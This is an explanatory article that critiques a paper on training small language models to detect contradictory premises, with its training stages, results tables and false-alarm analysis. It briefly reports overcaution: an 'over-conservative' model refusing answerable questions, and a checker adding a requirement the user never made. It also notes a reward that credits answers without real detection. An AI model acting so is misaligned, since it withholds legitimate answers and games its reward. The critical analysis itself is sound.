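All their problems come from one template. In the basic version, Anne is green or blue. Anyone green is cold, anyone blue is cold, anyone cold is rough, anyone rough is young, and anyone young is nice. The model must answer four questions, whether Anne is cold, rough, young and nice, and the correct answer to each is "true". The contradictory version adds that Anne is not cold or not nice, and the researchers count "false" as the correct answer to every question. A problem counts as solved only if every answer is right. Three small models without the special training solved all the basic problems but none of the contradictory ones.

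The first stage of training uses examples in which "Step 1: Verify facts" comes before any deductions. The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of texts. In each pair about a contradictory problem, the preferred text ends once the contradiction is identified, while the other contains a statement that the premises are consistent and continues with the deductions.

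A model can learn these lessons and still depend on the wording. "Anne is not cold or not nice" means the same as "It is not the case that Anne is both cold and nice", but accuracy could fall from 100% to 32.7% after a rewording of this kind. The third stage therefore penalizes the model for treating equivalent wordings differently. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

L = L<sub>CE</sub> + (λ/2T) × Σ<sub>t</sub> [KL<sub>t</sub>(x, x′) + KL<sub>t</sub>(x′, x)]

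Here x is the original problem and x′ is an equivalent version. L<sub>CE</sub> is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the correct text, and T is that text's length in tokens. KL<sub>t</sub> measures how much the model's probabilities for token t differ between the two versions, and is 0 if they are identical. The formula includes KL in both directions because the order of x and x′ affects the result. The constant λ sets the strength of the KL penalty, and the researchers used λ = 1.

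Suppose the next word can only be "halt" or "continue". If the model gives "halt" a probability of 0.9 with one wording and 0.6 with the other, the two KL values are about 0.23 and 0.31. Half their sum, 0.27, is this word's contribution before averaging over the whole text.

The fourth stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program that applies the rules one by one computes the correct answer. The reward is

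r = 1 if the two answers match, and r = −1 if they don't

An answer that the program can't read also gets −1. The loss for a piece of reasoning τ is −(r − b) log π(τ), where r is the reward, b is a running average of earlier rewards and π(τ) is the probability the model gives to τ. Training therefore makes reasoning more likely if its reward is above that average and less likely if it is below. Half of the problems at this stage have a rule removed, a contradiction added or their wording changed. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that writes "false" without finding the contradiction gets the same reward as one that finds it.

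The table shows the share of problems solved after each stage. The starting point for the larger model includes only the first stage.

| Model and training | Basic | Key rule removed | Contradiction added | Several rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, stages 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63.5% |
| With stage 3 | 81.2% | 59.0% | 34.4% | 99.3% |
| With stage 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.3% |
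| Qwen3-8B, stage 1 | 33.3% | 46.0% | 65.6% | 0.6% |
| With stage 3 | 54.9% | 50.3% | 34.4% | 100% |
| With stage 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Stage 3 nearly solved the wording problem but made the small model much less sensitive to real changes. Bao and colleagues report that its sensitivity fell from 1.0 to 0.47, which appears to be the average of its scores on problems with a missing rule and problems with a contradiction. They explain that the penalty discourages any change in response, including changes the facts require. But the formula compares only equivalent wordings, so it doesn't directly penalize a response to a contradiction. The model may have learned to ignore changes in general, or the extra training may have weakened what it learned earlier. Repeating stage 3 with λ set to 0 would help separate these explanations.

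The fourth stage restored the lost scores. But the small model already had perfect scores in the first three columns after the first two stages. Stages 3 and 4 together improved only its score on reworded problems, from 63.5% to 77.3%.

### How much the perfect scores show

The benchmark has 80 groups of problems for training and 20 for testing, all from the same template with different names and rules. A perfect test score shows that the model learned to handle this template, but the model could still miss a contradiction in a contract or a news report.

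The comparison with GPT-4o is also uneven. GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 56.0% of 800 questions about contradictory problems, and Bao and colleagues describe the rest as failures to stop. Given A, "if A then B" and "not B", GPT-4o often pointed out the inconsistency and then concluded B anyway. That is a fault if the user sees only the answer. But GPT-4o could answer only "true" or "false", so it had no way to report a conflict in its answer. The trained models had seen thousands of examples in which a contradiction meant "false", and GPT-4o had not learned this convention. The scoring partly favored GPT-4o, since it got credit for each question while the trained models had to answer every question in a problem correctly.

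The paper also gives conflicting scores for a model trained on the same mixture of problems without the verification step. The model solved 97.2% of contradictory problems according to one table and 0% according to another, though its other scores match. If the 97.2% figure is right, the extra examples alone taught the model to answer contradictory problems as expected, but if the 0% figure is right, they taught it nothing about contradictions.

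Tests outside the template are more informative. The researchers put a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, through all four stages and tested it on contradictions from two other benchmarks.

| Training | LogicNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.5% | 34.1% |
| Extra examples only | 65.2% | 41.5% |
| Examples that verify first | 92.4% | 78.3% |
| All four stages | 98.2% | 89.4% |

LogicNLI contains formal logic problems written in English, while MNLI contains pairs of everyday sentences. The improvement suggests that the model learned something that applies beyond problems like the one about Anne and her colors, and most of the improvement came from the examples that begin with verification. But the researchers told the model to begin by detecting a contradiction and used only the contradictory items from each dataset, so a program that always reported a contradiction would have scored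 100% on both.

### The cost of false alarms

On the original template, one comparison model, which combined ordinary chain of thought with DPO, solved 69.0% of the contradictory problems but only 26.3% of the basic ones. Bao and colleagues call it over-conservative. A model like this would refuse many answerable questions or wrongly answer "false".

When few questions have inconsistent premises, even a low rate of false alarms can make most warnings wrong. Suppose that 3% of questions have inconsistent premises, roughly the share that Kim and colleagues found in FOLIO, and that a checker catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 questions, it will correctly flag 270 and wrongly flag 485, so only 36% of its warnings will be right.

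Solver checks produce false alarms in several ways. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a reply follows the user's instructions, and analyzes 18 cases in which the system rejected a good reply. In 12 of them, GPT-4.1 had misjudged a condition that depended on the meaning of the text. In another, it had added a requirement the user never made. A false alarm can also damage correct work. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) warns that if a model mistranslates a valid proof step, the solver's feedback may point to an error where there is none.

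The harm from a false alarm depends a great deal on what the checker reports. If it reports only "false" or "inconsistent", the user loses the answer. If it quotes the original sentences behind a minimal conflicting set, the user can often see in a few seconds whether they really conflict. For Rockie, the set would have included the model's own assumption about animals, and a label showing that the assumption came from the model would have helped the user find the mistake.

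### Consistent premises that are false

Even with a perfect translation, a solver returns "sat" for the premise that the Library of Congress has 50 books, because the premise is consistent.

Conflict-Aware Fusion has the same limit. The program that assigns its rewards treats every fact in the problem as true and checks only what follows from those facts. If someone added to the problem that 10% of those 50 books are in German, the program would reward the model for answering 5 and penalize it for objecting.

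Adding the library's real size as a premise would make the premises inconsistent, and either method could catch the error. But someone has to know the premise is needed and find the right figure.
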